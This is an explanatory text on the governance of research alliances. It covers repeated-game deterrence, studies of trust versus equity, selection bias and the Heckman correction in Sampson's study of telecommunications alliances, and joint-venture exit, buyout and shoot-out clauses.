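Game theorists analyse assurance with a repeated game. Suppose cooperation is worth *v* to a firm in each period, and cheating would gain it *G* once. Its partner would notice and never work with it again. If nobody cheats, the relationship continues to the next period with probability *d*. The future business that the firm would lose by cheating is worth

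*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*)

The firm therefore cooperates when *dv*/(1 − *d*) is at least *G*. If *v* is 10 and *G* is 30, *d* must be at least 0.75. At that probability, the alliance lasts three more periods on average, and these are worth the 30 the firm could gain by cheating. At 0.9, future periods are worth 90, so the firm has a strong reason to cooperate, but at 0.5 they are worth only 10, less than it could gain by cheating.

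Future business can be added to the earlier deterrence condition:

*sL* + *H* + *pD* + *dv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *G*

In the earlier example, a partner with a one-fifth share would gain 30 by cheating but lose only 16 on its shares, so it had to post a hostage worth 14. Future business worth 14 would deter it equally well. If *v* is 10, this requires *d* to be about 0.58. In this sense, a long relationship can replace part of a shareholding or a hostage.

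However, future business deters only the cheating that a partner is likely to discover. If the chance of discovery is one half, future business must be worth 60 to deter cheating that gains 30, and *d* must rise from 0.75 to about 0.86. As with hostages, this is a serious limitation in joint research, where poor effort is hard to detect.

### When a partner expects to pull ahead or leave

If both firms know which project will be their last, neither has future business to protect during it. Each therefore expects the other to cheat in that project, whatever happens in the one before, so the threat of ending the relationship no longer deters cheating in the earlier project either. The same reasoning applies to every project before that. Firms rarely reason so strictly, and they usually don't know the end date, but a partner that plans to leave soon is still much more dangerous than its record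 suggests.

A firm may also stop needing its partner because it expects a decisive lead. Suppose the relationship would otherwise continue with probability 0.9, but one firm sees a 20% chance in each period of a breakthrough that would make its partner useless. Its *d* is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its future business is worth about 26, so it would do better to take the 30 now. A partner that does not know about the possible breakthrough will think the future business is worth 90 and feel safe.

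If the partner does know, it also expects the relationship to end sooner and has less reason to cooperate, so both firms may start holding back before either has a lead. The prospect of a lead can also raise *G*. If the knowledge that a firm could take would win it a market worth 200, *d* would have to be above 0.95 to deter the firm from taking it.

Outside opportunities can have a similar effect. Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan (2026), in *Managing Alliance Portfolio Interdependencies for Innovation*, recount a case study of a biotechnology firm and a drug company, given the pseudonyms Rummidgen and Plethora. After their alliance began, Rummidgen formed others with drug companies in closely related fields. When it extended the original alliance for a year, it demanded 20% more funding. Plethora complained that it no longer got the same attention and accused Rummidgen of making the alliance's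 technology available to others. Whether or not the accusation was fair, working together had made Plethora trust Rummidgen less.

### Do familiar partners use less equity?

Most later studies have not reproduced Gulati's result. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal list 17 studies, including his, that tested whether earlier alliances between the partners affect their use of equity or of more hierarchical forms.

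| Effect of earlier alliances between the partners | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Less equity or hierarchy | 4 |
| No significant effect | 9 |
| More equity | 3 |
| Depends on the form of the earlier alliances | 1 |

Even the four supporting studies are not fully independent, because two of them, Gulati's article and his later one with Singh, use the same sample of 2,400 alliances. One of the nine studies with no significant effect found more equity among familiar partners in innovation alliances, though not in its full sample.

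Some of the nine studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Sampson's, for example, had 232 alliances. But sample size cannot explain all nine results, since Phene and Tallman found no significant effect in 2,552 biotechnology alliances. Filson and Morales, however, found less equity among familiar partners in 4,344 alliances in the same industry. This difference may be partly because Filson and Morales examined equity links in general, while Phene and Tallman examined joint ventures. Familiarity could reduce the use of minority stakes without affecting joint ventures.

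Habit may also explain the mixed results. García-Canal and colleagues studied 2,456 technology alliances that European firms formed in the 1990s. Partners that had founded a joint venture together before were more likely to found another, while those that had used a contract were less likely to found one. The researchers think that partners develop routines for one form and can reuse them only if they keep to that form.

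Suppose each earlier contract between two firms lowers the chance that their next alliance is a joint venture by 5 percentage points, and each earlier joint venture raises it by 15. If a researcher counts all earlier alliances together, familiarity will appear to reduce the use of joint ventures when more than three quarters of those alliances were contracts, and to increase it when fewer were. Either result could occur even if trust had no effect.

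Frankort and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their study of about 600 biotechnology research alliances and treat repeated alliances as a proxy for both trust and routines. They also controlled for how many contracts and joint ventures each firm had formed with any partner. In the models that also accounted for the partner's patents, this general experience had no significant effect on the choice between a contract and a joint venture. So if habit matters, it may develop within a particular pair of firms more than within either firm alone.

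### Did working together create the trust?

Firms choose whether to work together again. Suppose ten pairs of firms each complete a first alliance, and four of the pairs get on badly and separate. The six that form a second alliance may have been compatible and honest from the beginning. If so, a researcher would find that second alliances need less equity, even though the first alliances changed nobody's behaviour.

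Despite this self-selection, a firm's experience with a partner is still useful. A partner that has behaved well is probably safer, whether the first alliance made it reliable or only revealed that it was. But the distinction matters to anyone who hopes to build trust by starting two wary firms on a small project, since the project may only confirm that they should not work together.

Familiar partners may also use less equity in a new alliance because their earlier equity still protects them. Two firms that already own a joint venture together have something to lose if they quarrel over a new contract. In that case, a researcher who credits trust would be mistaking the effect of the earlier equity for the effect of trust.

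The number of earlier alliances is a crude measure of trust. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, studied suppliers' relationships with two American carmakers. They found that trust did not grow steadily with shared history, and that the relationships went through an early period of ambivalence. *Working Together and Working It Out*, a study of 102 contract disputes handled by a European law firm, raises the possibility that past conflicts undermine the trust that familiarity would otherwise bring.

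Trust that does not depend on the partners having worked together would provide better evidence. *In country we trust?* (Kwon, Haleblian and Hagedoorn, 2016) compared the form of international research alliances with how much people in one Western European country trust those in another. Firms were more likely to use a contract when their country trusted the partner's country more. Selection and shared routines cannot easily explain this result, since national trust exists before two firms meet. Countries that trust each other may still be similar in ways that make joint work easier, although the study controlled for various other explanations.

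They also found partial support for the idea that national trust matters less when firms have better information about each other, for example from repeated alliances. This would make sense if managers use nationality as a substitute for knowing the partner. If so, the trust behind a contract may be based on a stereotype. A firm that skips equity because it thinks well of its partner's country saves money without learning whether this particular partner will cheat.

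### Trust and contracts together

Trust may replace equity without replacing the contract. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) argue that firms need both contracts and relational governance, which means managing a relationship through trust and norms such as sharing information. A contract makes expectations clear but always has gaps, and relational governance helps the partners deal with them.

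Poppo and Zenger surveyed firms buying information services and found that managers who used more customised contracts also used more relational governance, and that the combination was associated with better performance. This is evidence against the view that a detailed contract reduces trust. It does not prove that each makes the other more effective, because managers may put more work into both when a deal is important.

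Puranam and Vanneste show that the effect of trust also depends on how managers choose formal governance (contracts and ownership). Some managers may decide how much protection a deal needs and use formal governance to provide whatever trust does not. If a deal needs 10 units of protection, they add 6 when trust provides 4 but only 3 when trust provides 7, so trust replaces some formal governance.

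Other managers may add formal governance until adding more is no longer worthwhile. Trust changes their choice only if it changes the value of additional governance. It may raise that value, because partners who trust each other can apply an ambiguous clause sensibly instead of exploiting it. It may also lower that value if strict controls stop trust from growing by making good behaviour look like compliance.

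A simplified version of the model shows both effects. Let *C* be the amount of formal governance and *t* the trust that the partners start with, and suppose the net benefit is

4*C* + *t* + (*m* − *e*)*Ct* − *C*²/2

where *m* measures how much trust adds to the value of governance and *e* how much governance erodes trust. The best choice of *C* is 4 + (*m* − *e*)*t*. With no trust, it is 4. If *t* is 2, *m* is 0.5 and *e* is 0, the best choice rises to 5. If *e* is 1 instead, it falls to 3.

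Gulati's result and Poppo and Zenger's are therefore compatible, especially as they concern different choices. Partners who have worked together before could decide against a joint company and still write a longer contract. Their earlier projects may have taught them what can go wrong, and so what the contract should cover. If it covers those problems, the partners need equity less, even if they trust each other no more than before.

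Studies of contracts partly support this explanation. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal report that Ryall and Sampson examined 52 joint technology development contracts and found that those between firms with earlier alliances were more detailed. But Reuer and Ariño, who studied 436 alliances of Spanish firms, found that familiar partners wrote fewer clauses about coordination.

Reuer and Ariño found that earlier alliances had no significant effect on clauses for enforcing the contract, which Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal take as a sign that earlier alliances affect some types of clause differently from others. If trust made protection unnecessary, one would expect firms to drop enforcement clauses first, but these are often boilerplate, so dropping them would save little. Equity is much more expensive, so firms have more reason to give it up when they feel safe.

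### Physical assets and know-how

The value of relational governance also depends on what the partners contribute. Hoetker and Mellewigt (2004), in *Choice and Performance of Governance Mechanisms*, compared physical assets with knowledge in alliances in German telecommunications. They classed joint teams, direct contact between managers and shared decision-making as relational governance, and budgets, technical reports and standard procedures as contractual governance.

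One argument is that contracts suit physical assets because the partners can specify terms, such as a generator's delivery date, that a court can check. It is hard to specify in a contract when a partner's engineers must have mastered a new technique, so knowledge needs more flexible arrangements, in which people solve problems together as they arise.

The results broadly matched this argument. Firms used more contractual governance when physical assets were involved and more relational governance when knowledge was. Relational governance improved performance in alliances that depended on knowledge but worsened it where physical assets were involved. Meetings and joint teams take up time, and a partner that only has to deliver equipment may not need them. Alliances that depend heavily on both kinds of asset face a dilemma, because relational governance could help with one and hurt with the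 other.

Joint teams also increase the risk that knowledge will leak to the partner. Hoetker and Mellewigt compared ways of managing an alliance, so their results do not show that joint teams protect this knowledge as well as shared ownership does.

One suggestion is for partners to begin with projects based on physical assets and share knowledge only once they have built a relationship. This limits the early losses if a partner proves unreliable. But a partner that wants the knowledge has a reason to behave well until it gets it. For example, a firm may deliver equipment on time when cheating would gain it only 5, then cheat when the knowledge at stake is worth 200.

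## Does matching the structure to the hazard improve results?

If discriminating alignment is right, firms that match the structure of an alliance to its hazards should do better than firms that don't. Most of the alliance studies so far examine which structures firms choose, but a common choice can still be a poor one. Comparing the results of joint ventures with those of contracts can also give the wrong answer, even with perfect data.

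### Why a plain comparison misleads

Suppose some projects are hard because a partner could easily cheat, and others are easy. The table shows the value of each kind of project under each structure.

| | Joint venture | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard project | 60 | 50 |
| Easy project | 80 | 100 |

If every firm chooses well, hard projects become joint ventures and easy ones use contracts. Joint ventures then average 60 and contracts average 100. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that joint ventures reduce value by 40, although they add 10 on the hard projects.

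Self-selection bias arises when firms choose a structure for reasons that also affect the results. Masten (1993), in *Transaction Costs, Mistakes, and Performance*, argued that anyone assessing how well a structure performs must account for managers' choice of it. Otherwise the estimate mixes the effect of the structure with the effect of whatever led firms to adopt it.

One remedy is to compare hard projects only with other hard projects. But if every firm chooses well, no hard projects use contracts, so there is nothing to compare the joint ventures with. The test therefore depends on some firms choosing the wrong structure. Suppose there are 100 hard projects and 100 easy ones, and 10 of each have the wrong structure. Joint ventures now average 62 and contracts 95, so comparing the overall averages is still badly misleading. Comparing within each group, however, shows that joint ventures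 do better by 10 on hard projects and worse by 20 on easy ones.

Sampson gives reasons why firms might choose the wrong structure. Managers rely on rules of thumb when they are uncertain, and may overestimate what they can manage by contract. Senior executives often agree on what each firm will contribute without addressing the structure. She expects competition to correct such mistakes slowly, as firms see how earlier alliances turned out.

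A harder problem is that researchers rarely know everything that made a project difficult. A database may record how many partners an alliance had, but not that one of them had a reputation for poaching engineers. If the firms knew this and formed a joint venture because of it, their project was more difficult than a contractual alliance that looks the same in the data.

### The Heckman correction

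In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a two-stage method for dealing with such hidden reasons. In the first stage, the researcher uses a probit model to estimate each alliance's chance of being a joint venture from its recorded features. Those features largely explain why an alliance with a 90% chance becomes a joint venture, but if one with a 10% chance does so, its partners probably had a strong reason that the researcher cannot see.

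The inverse Mills ratio estimates how strong that hidden reason is on average:

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

Here *z* is the alliance's score in the probit model, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*, which equals the predicted chance of a joint venture. The ratio is about 0.2 when the chance is 90%, 0.8 when it is 50% and 1.75 when it is 10%. For alliances that chose a contract, the formula is −φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)).

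In the second stage, the researcher adds this ratio to the regression that explains performance. Its coefficient shows whether firms with strong hidden reasons for their choice did better or worse than others. If the method works, the other coefficients no longer include the effect of those reasons.

The method works best with a variable that affects the choice of structure but has no other effect on results, which economists call an exclusion restriction. A tax break for locally incorporated companies might qualify if it encouraged joint ventures but did not affect the quality of their research. Without such a variable, the ratio is a curved function of variables already in the regression, and the researcher can separate the effect of hidden reasons from that of those variables only by relying on the assumed shape of the curve.

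Many researchers have used the method without meeting this condition. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for Endogeneity*, reviewed 165 relevant papers from leading strategy and organisation journals and found that only 54 claimed a valid exclusion restriction.

### Sampson's 464 alliances

The main test for research alliances is Sampson's study of 464 alliances that telecommunications-equipment firms began between 1991 and 1993. They involved 487 firms from 34 countries, and just over half of the alliances were international. Only 65 were equity joint ventures, and the other 399 were pooling contracts.

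In the first stage, firms were more likely to choose a joint venture for next-generation technology, for alliances with more than two partners and in countries where the law was weak. The strength of patent protection seemed to matter at first, but its effect disappeared once Sampson included broader measures of courts and the rule of law. Firms may therefore care more about whether they can enforce agreements in general than about patent law.

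In one exception to the theory, the least ambitious projects were also more likely to be joint ventures than moderately ambitious ones. Sampson suggests that the least ambitious projects were complex in another way, since 51% of them crossed borders, compared with 38% of the most ambitious ones.

In the second stage, she measured performance by the American patents each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began. She weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, because heavily cited patents tend to be more valuable. She also accounted for the patents the firm and its partners had obtained in the four years before the alliance. She ran separate regressions for firms in contracts and firms in joint ventures, so a feature such as an extra partner could help under one structure and hurt under the other.

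Sampson then used the predicted chance that an alliance would be a joint venture to measure its hazard. She classed alliances with a chance below 40% as low-hazard and those above 60% as high-hazard, and dropped the rest. She predicted how many weighted patents a typical firm that had chosen the "wrong" structure for its hazard level would have under each structure.

| | Pooling contract | Joint venture |
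|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | 107 | 26 |
| High hazard | 109 | 113 |

As the theory predicts, contracts did better at low hazard and joint ventures did better at high hazard. A firm that formed a joint venture for a low-hazard project lost about three quarters of its predicted patents, while one that used a contract for a high-hazard project lost less than 4%. When Sampson split the alliances at 50% instead, predicted patents at low hazard were 107 for contracts and 32 for joint ventures, and at high hazard they were 111 for contracts and 124 for joint ventures.

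She states in her introduction that choosing the right structure improved results by 138% on average. That figure matches the mean of the four gains from the two ways of splitting the sample: 307%, 4%, 231% and 12%. It describes neither group well, and the two large percentages dominate it because the joint ventures started with so few predicted patents.

Sampson's combined comparison gives a more modest gain of 61% to 62%. Under the first split, firms with the right structure have 220 patents (107 plus 113 in the table) and firms with the wrong one have 135 (26 plus 109). Of the 85 extra patents, 81 come from low-hazard alliances, so the study is much stronger evidence against unnecessary joint ventures than for necessary ones.

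### Why did unnecessary joint ventures do so badly?

Sampson's main explanation is that bureaucracy is especially harmful to research. She draws on work by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole to argue that this harm is greatest when a project depends more on ideas than on equipment. If so, bureaucracy should do less harm to a venture that mainly needs an expensive plant.

Firms using contracts for hazardous projects may also have found other ways to protect themselves. Sampson suggests that they could divide the research into stages and assign each partner a different stage. They may also have accepted some risk of leakage to get a new product sooner, for example because they were losing market share.

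Joint ventures may look worse than they were because Sampson counted patents for only four years. Among firms in joint ventures, those developing next-generation technology had about two thirds fewer weighted patents than those with moderately ambitious projects. Firms in contractual alliances showed no significant difference. Sampson acknowledges that joint ventures may take on longer projects whose patents come later, in which case she has overstated the harm from bureaucracy.

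Patents may also be a biased measure. Sampson counted the patents of each firm and its subsidiaries, but a directory may not list a venture that two firms own equally as a subsidiary of either. Any patents the venture filed in its own name would then be missing from both parents' counts. Partners under a contract may also patent more because they are less protected from each other, whereas a joint venture may be able to keep the same invention secret.

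The correction for unobserved reasons for choosing a structure could account for much of the gap. In the regression for joint ventures, the inverse Mills ratio has a coefficient of −2.085, so firms that formed a joint venture when the model gave that choice a low probability patented much less. This term alone makes predicted patents about 86% lower for a venture with a predicted probability of 10% than for one with 50%. Alliances with a low predicted probability are also the ones placed in the low-hazard group.

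Other estimates in the same regression point in the opposite direction. Extra partners and next-generation technology make an alliance more hazardous by Sampson's measure, yet firms in joint ventures with these features had fewer patents. Something else must make the high-hazard ventures look better, most likely the inverse Mills ratio, because her formula uses all the variables in the regression. Differences in the partners' expertise could also contribute.

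Suppose two firms form a joint venture mainly to share a factory and expect few patents. Their hidden reason for choosing the venture also explains why they patent so little, so switching to a contract would not bring them to 107 patents. The prediction of 107 does not account for this, because the ratio has almost no effect in the regression for contracts. Sampson added a measure of trade barriers to check whether firms were using alliances to enter protected markets, and her results barely changed, but that is only one of many possible hidden reasons.

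### More partners, fewer patents

The protection and coordination arguments both imply that joint ventures are more useful when there are more partners, and firms in Sampson's sample seem to have chosen structures accordingly. Her summary statistics imply that 28% of alliances with more than two partners were joint ventures (24 of 86), compared with 11% of two-partner alliances (41 of 378). The difference remained significant after she accounted for the alliances' other features.

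The results went the other way. Among firms in joint ventures, those with more than one partner had about 80% fewer weighted patents than those with a single partner, other things being equal. In contractual alliances, having extra partners made no significant difference. Sampson concludes that large groups may be easier to manage by contract, because each firm can make more decisions on its own.

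Consensus becomes harder with more partners because every one of them must agree. If each partner had a 90% chance of approving a useful change, independently of the others, two partners would both approve it 81% of the time, five would all approve it 59% of the time, and ten would do so 35% of the time. A venture can avoid some of this difficulty by letting a majority decide or by giving its managers more freedom.

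Extra partners seem to make bureaucracy more expensive as well as contracting harder, contrary to the assumption behind the hazard threshold *h*\*. If they raise the cost of a joint venture more than the cost of a contract, a larger group should be less willing to form a joint venture, even though its members have more opportunities to cheat.

However, the evidence comes from only 24 ventures. Two-partner ventures can account for at most 82 of the 188 observations of firms in joint ventures, so more than half come from these 24. Sampson adjusted her margins of error for firms that appeared in several alliances, but apparently not for several firms in the same alliance. The failure of one large venture could lower the figures for all its members, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

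Patents filed by the venture itself are also more likely to go uncounted when there are more partners. If there are two owners, one may hold a majority and list the venture as a subsidiary, but none of five equal owners has a majority. The venture could then produce many patents that appear in no partner's total. This could explain why firms in joint ventures did worse with extra partners, but not why firms using contracts did no worse.

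Firms in international joint ventures had about 60% fewer weighted patents than firms in domestic joint ventures, but whether a contractual alliance was international made no significant difference. Sampson suggests that joint management is harder across borders. Firms with previous alliance experience did better in joint ventures, though the evidence for this is weaker, and experience had no significant effect in contractual alliances.

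Joint ventures appeared to do better when partners had different expertise. On Sampson's 0-to-1 scale of diversity in expertise, greater diversity was associated with more patents up to about 0.63 in contractual alliances and 0.75 in joint ventures. This is consistent with both the protection argument and the knowledge-based view.

### How reliable is the result?

The high-hazard comparison is the weakest part of the study. Joint ventures made up 14% of the sample, so the average predicted probability of choosing one must also be about 14%. At most 23% of the alliances could have had a probability above 60%, even if all the others had a probability of zero. The true share was probably far lower, and the comparison covers only the alliances in this group that still chose a contract. Sampson does not report group sizes or a margin of error for the predictions, so the difference between 109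 and 113 could easily be due to chance.

The first-stage model was also poor at identifying joint ventures. It classified 86% of the alliances correctly, which is no better than guessing "contract" every time. Some of the firms that Sampson counts as choosing the wrong structure may therefore have chosen the right one for reasons missing from her data.

A firm's technological capabilities can affect how costly it is to manage a given hazard by contract (Mayer and Salomon, 2006). A firm with strong engineers may be able to tell from a partner's test results that the partner has assigned its weaker people to the project. Another firm with the same project might need a seat on a joint board to find out. It can therefore be reasonable for the first firm to choose a contract and the second a joint venture.

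Firm-wide patents are a very indirect measure of what one alliance produced. Some firms in the sample belonged to dozens of research alliances, and Sampson had no reliable way to link a patent to a particular one. The median observation had 13 weighted patents in the four years, while the average was 462 because a few firms patented heavily. The legal form of a single alliance seems unlikely to typically change a firm's total by 81. More plausibly, the estimate also reflects differences between firms that the controls missed.

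The study's exclusion restrictions are also doubtful. Sampson included features such as the quality of courts in the first stage but left them out of the second. This helps only if those features affect patents solely through the choice of structure, and firms from countries with weak courts may file fewer American patents whatever structure they choose. She reports that her estimates changed little when she added all the first-stage features to the second stage. That is somewhat reassuring, but the correction then relies entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

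Random errors in classifying hazards would usually make the benefit of a good match look smaller than it is, but the missing patents and the hidden reasons could make unnecessary joint ventures look more harmful than they are. The direction of Sampson's low-hazard result is believable, because a joint venture has real drawbacks and little to protect against when the hazard is low, but the size of the penalty is much less certain.

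### Evidence from other kinds of study

Selection can also bias comparisons of outsourcing and internal production. Dalsace, Leiblein and Reuer (2002), in *Do Make or Buy Decisions Matter?*, show that ordinary models can wrongly suggest that outsourcing improves a firm's technological performance. Once they account for firm and transaction features, neither outsourcing nor internal production is better in itself, and performance depends on whether the firm's choice suits the contractual hazards. This agrees with Sampson's general conclusion, although internal production is a bigger step than forming a joint venture.

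Few studies have directly tested the effect of a good match. *Organizing Around Transaction Costs* (Crook, Combs and colleagues, 2013) combined 143 studies of transaction-cost theory, but only five measured whether matching transactions to structures improved performance. The correlation between matching and performance was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.19. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in performance.

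Crook and colleagues, citing Masten, suggest that the effect may look small because firms that choose very badly go out of business, so researchers mostly see firms that chose fairly well. In the invented example, a firm that uses a contract for a hard project loses 10, but if most such firms fail and disappear from the data, the survivors may have lost only 2. Another possible explanation is that structure matters less than the choice of partner or the quality of the research. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

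A more precise measure of fit might help. Sampson's method classifies each firm's choice as either right or wrong. *Contract Specificity and Its Performance Implications*, a study of firms buying information technology, instead measures how far each contract's level of detail is above or below the expected level. A similar approach for joint ventures could measure how much authority the board has, since a venture whose board meets twice a year is very different from one that needs unanimous consent for every task.

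Newer statistical methods are designed to work without an exclusion restriction. One is the Gaussian copula, which uses the shape of a variable's distribution to separate its effect from that of hidden factors. Eckert and Hohberger, in *Addressing Endogeneity Without Instrumental Variables*, describe it as promising but say that its limitations are not yet fully understood. It probably offers little help in comparing joint ventures with contracts, because the choice between them is a variable with only two values, and its distribution has very little shape to use.

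Experiments can measure selection directly by imposing a structure on some people and letting others choose it. Cooper, Ioannou and Qi (2017) did this with pay in *Coordination with Endogenous Contracts*. High performance pay was about twice as effective when participants got it through a market as when the experimenters imposed it. The researchers attribute 73% of this effect to selection, meaning that different people ended up with the contract, and the rest to strategic anticipation, which concerns what participants expect of each other.

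If something similar happens in alliances, partners that choose a joint venture may do well partly because they were already more committed. Requiring reluctant firms to form one would then achieve less than a comparison of existing ventures suggests. Individual pay differs greatly from a board shared by two companies, but the experiment shows that selection effects can be large enough to change the conclusion.

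*When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, Park and Russo's 1996 study of electronics joint ventures, identifies competition between the partners outside the venture as an important factor in failure. The study covers only joint ventures, so it cannot show whether rivals would have done better with a contract. But it suggests that shared ownership may be a weak safeguard when a partner can gain more in its own market than it would lose on its stake in the venture.

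## How do exit, buyout and dissolution terms change the safeguard?

A partner may leave a joint venture if it expects to gain more outside it. What it loses by leaving depends on the exit terms, but Landeo and Spier (2013) observe in *Shotguns and Deadlocks* that business partners often fail to plan for a separation.

A shareholding deters cheating only if the partner who cheats still owns the shares when they lose value. In the earlier example, a partner with a half share could gain 30 by cheating but stayed honest because it would lose 40 on its shares. Suppose the venture is worth 200 and this partner has the right to sell its half to the other partner for 95 at any time. It can then cheat, sell, and lose only 5 on its shares. The other partner loses 75, because its own half falls by 40 and it pays 95 for shares now worth 60.

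Making exit expensive discourages partners from cheating and then selling out, but it exposes them to hold-up. Suppose a partner's half is worth 100 if both cooperate, but only 20 if the other partner blocks every decision. The other partner can then demand concessions worth almost 80. A right to sell for 70 would limit the demand to 30. If cheating gains a partner 30, then 70 is also the highest exit price that deters it, because the cheat would lose 30 on its shares. A lower price would also deter cheating but would leave partners easier to exploit.

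The partners could agree to pay a departing firm full value for its shares if it has been honest and less if it has cheated. But someone would then have to decide whether it had cheated, and shared ownership was meant to make that decision unnecessary.

### Lock-ups and limits on transfer

A lock-up bars the partners from selling their shares for a set period, such as the first five years. This protects a firm that has built specialised equipment for the venture, because its partner cannot leave early. But the partner can abuse the lock-up by withholding cooperation while the firm cannot leave either. Both firms also know when the lock-up will end and the deterrent will weaken.

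A contract may also require each partner's consent before the other sells its stake, so that neither has to share a board with a competitor. A partner can abuse this by refusing every outside buyer until the seller accepts the partner's own low offer. American law on limited liability companies (LLCs) imposes a similar limit by default. Landeo and Spier explain that a member can sell its right to profits, but the buyer gets no say in running the company unless the other members admit the buyer as a member. Outsiders are unlikely to pay full price for such a stake.

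A right of first refusal lets a partner match an outsider's offer before the sale goes ahead. It protects the partner that stays and seems fair to the seller, but it discourages outsiders from bidding. Suppose the shares are worth either 30 or 50, and only the partners know which. An outsider that offers 40 will get the shares only when they are worth 30, because the partner will match the offer when they are worth 50. A careful outsider therefore offers 30, which lets the partner buy the shares for 30 even when they are worth 50.

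### Options to sell or buy

A put option lets a partner sell its shares to the other partner on terms set in the contract. It protects a partner that the other could otherwise exploit, but the holder can sell just before bad news comes out. A call option lets a partner buy the other's shares, which protects a firm whose own products depend on the venture. If that firm also runs the venture, it can abuse the option by delaying a product launch until it has bought the shares cheaply.

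How well a buyout clause protects a partner depends largely on how the contract sets the price. A fixed price goes out of date. Landeo and Spier point out that a formula based on the company's accounts may value property at its original cost and leave out working methods and customer relationships. An outside appraiser is expensive and often knows less than the partners. A seller can protect itself with a clause that pays it more if the buyer later resells at a higher price. In one New York case, an owner bought out its partner and then sold the company for 250% of the stated valuation. The court held that the buyer had owed the seller a duty to disclose what it knew.

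Some contracts let one partner buy the other's shares at a discount if the other commits a breach. The discount is a hostage in Williamson's sense and, as with other hostages, the partner who stands to collect it may invent a breach to do so. The discount may also be too small to deter a real breach. With a 10% discount on a half share worth 100, a partner that could gain 30 from a breach would lose only 10.

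### Deadlock and shoot-out clauses

Research on joint ventures incorporated in the United States between 1985 and 2000 found that about 80% had two partners and that more than 70% of those two-partner ventures split the equity equally (cited in Brooks, Landeo and Spier, *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, 2009 working paper, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2010). With equal votes, neither firm can overrule the other, but either can stop the business.

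Landeo and Spier describe a Delaware case in which Matt Haley and Greg Talcott each owned half of a company that leased land to a restaurant at a below-market rent. Talcott fired Haley from the restaurant, but Haley could not change the lease without Talcott's agreement. Their contract had an exit clause, but using it would not have released Haley from his personal guarantee of the company's mortgage loan, so the court dissolved the company instead.

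A deadlock procedure might send a dispute to the parent companies' chief executives, then to a mediator or a director with a casting vote. This protects partners that want to continue. But if the last step is a forced sale, a partner that wants the other's shares may create a deadlock to get them.

One such last step is a shoot-out clause, also called a Texas shoot-out or shotgun clause. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's shares or sell its own at that price. Suppose two equal owners, A and B, each value a half share at 40. If A names 35, B will buy and A will lose 5. If A names 45, B will sell and A will overpay by 5. A therefore does best to name 40, as long as B can afford to buy.

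Now suppose B can raise only 30, and A names a price of 31. B would gain 9 by buying at that price, but it doesn't have the money, so it must sell and lose 9 to A. The less B can raise, the more A can gain. If B could raise only 10, A could name 11 and gain 29.

Contracts can reduce the danger by giving the other partner time to raise money, typically 30 to 60 days, or by letting it pay in instalments. B could also act first and name a price of 39. A would rather buy at that price than sell, so B would lose only 1. If A chose to sell anyway, B could not pay, so the contract should say what happens in that case. Courts offer limited help. One New York court upheld a shoot-out clause despite the owners' unequal wealth, because they had not negotiated any protection for the poorer one. Raising money is probably hardest in a research venture, because lenders cannot easily judge what the technology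 is worth.

### Who should name the price?

A partner that knows less about the business is also at a disadvantage. Landeo and Spier tested this with 62 students, paired as equal owners of an imaginary business. Under a single owner, the business had a 75% chance of being worth 250 and a 25% chance of being worth 500, but only one member of each pair knew its actual value. The table shows the average payoff of the member who didn't know.

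| Value of the business | Less-informed owner names the price | Better-informed owner names the price |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 113 | 137 |
| 500 | 139 | 258 |

The less-informed owner did better when the better-informed owner had to name the price, especially if the business was valuable. Landeo and Spier emphasise that equal splits of the valuable business rose from 7% to 40% under this rule. But equal splits of the less valuable business fell from 82% to 60%, so they became slightly less common across all rounds. The experiment therefore supports the rule as a way to protect the less-informed owner, but not as a reliable way to get an equal split.

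Differences in ability can call for the opposite rule. Suppose the business is worth 500 if the better manager owns it all and 400 if the other partner does. If both know this, the better manager can name a price of 201, and the other partner will sell. If the weaker manager names the price, it can ask 249, and the better manager will buy. The better manager often also knows more about the business, so the partners may have to choose which disadvantage the contract should correct. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) finds that outcomes are unequal and inefficient when one owner knows more and the contract does not say who must name the price.

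### Why partners rarely use shoot-outs

Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of American real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents included shoot-out clauses in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used them. The survey was small, and it does not show whether the partners seldom fell out or settled their disputes in other ways.

Brooks and colleagues argue that a partner can usually do better with an ordinary offer than by triggering the clause. Suppose a deadlocked business is worth 400 but would be worth 500 with a single owner. A partner that triggers the clause does best to name a price of 250 for a half share, which splits the gain equally. If it instead makes an ordinary offer of 201 for the other half, its partner should accept, since that half is worth only 200 in the deadlock, and the buyer keeps 299. Such offers can fail when one partner knows more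 than the other, and the firms then stay together and forgo the gain from single ownership.

Brooks and colleagues tested this with 116 students. When both members of a pair knew what the business was worth, more than 90% of offers were ordinary ones, and the pair failed to separate in 15% of cases. When a less-informed partner made the offer and the business was valuable, 51% failed. They conclude that contracts should make the shoot-out compulsory if the partners have similar abilities and money. In their experiment, a refusal ended the bargaining, but real partners could respond to a low offer by triggering the clause themselves, which should make low offers less attractive.

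Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle had a shoot-out clause in their Russian brewing venture. Instead of triggering it, Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. Scottish & Newcastle claimed that this breached the venture agreement, but accepted the takeover in April 2008 after months of costly negotiation. Partners can prevent this with a clause that lets each buy the other's shares if a third party acquires the other's parent.

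An exit clause may help even if partners rarely use it. In *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022), each owner prefers the other to trigger the clause, which discourages both from ending the venture too soon.

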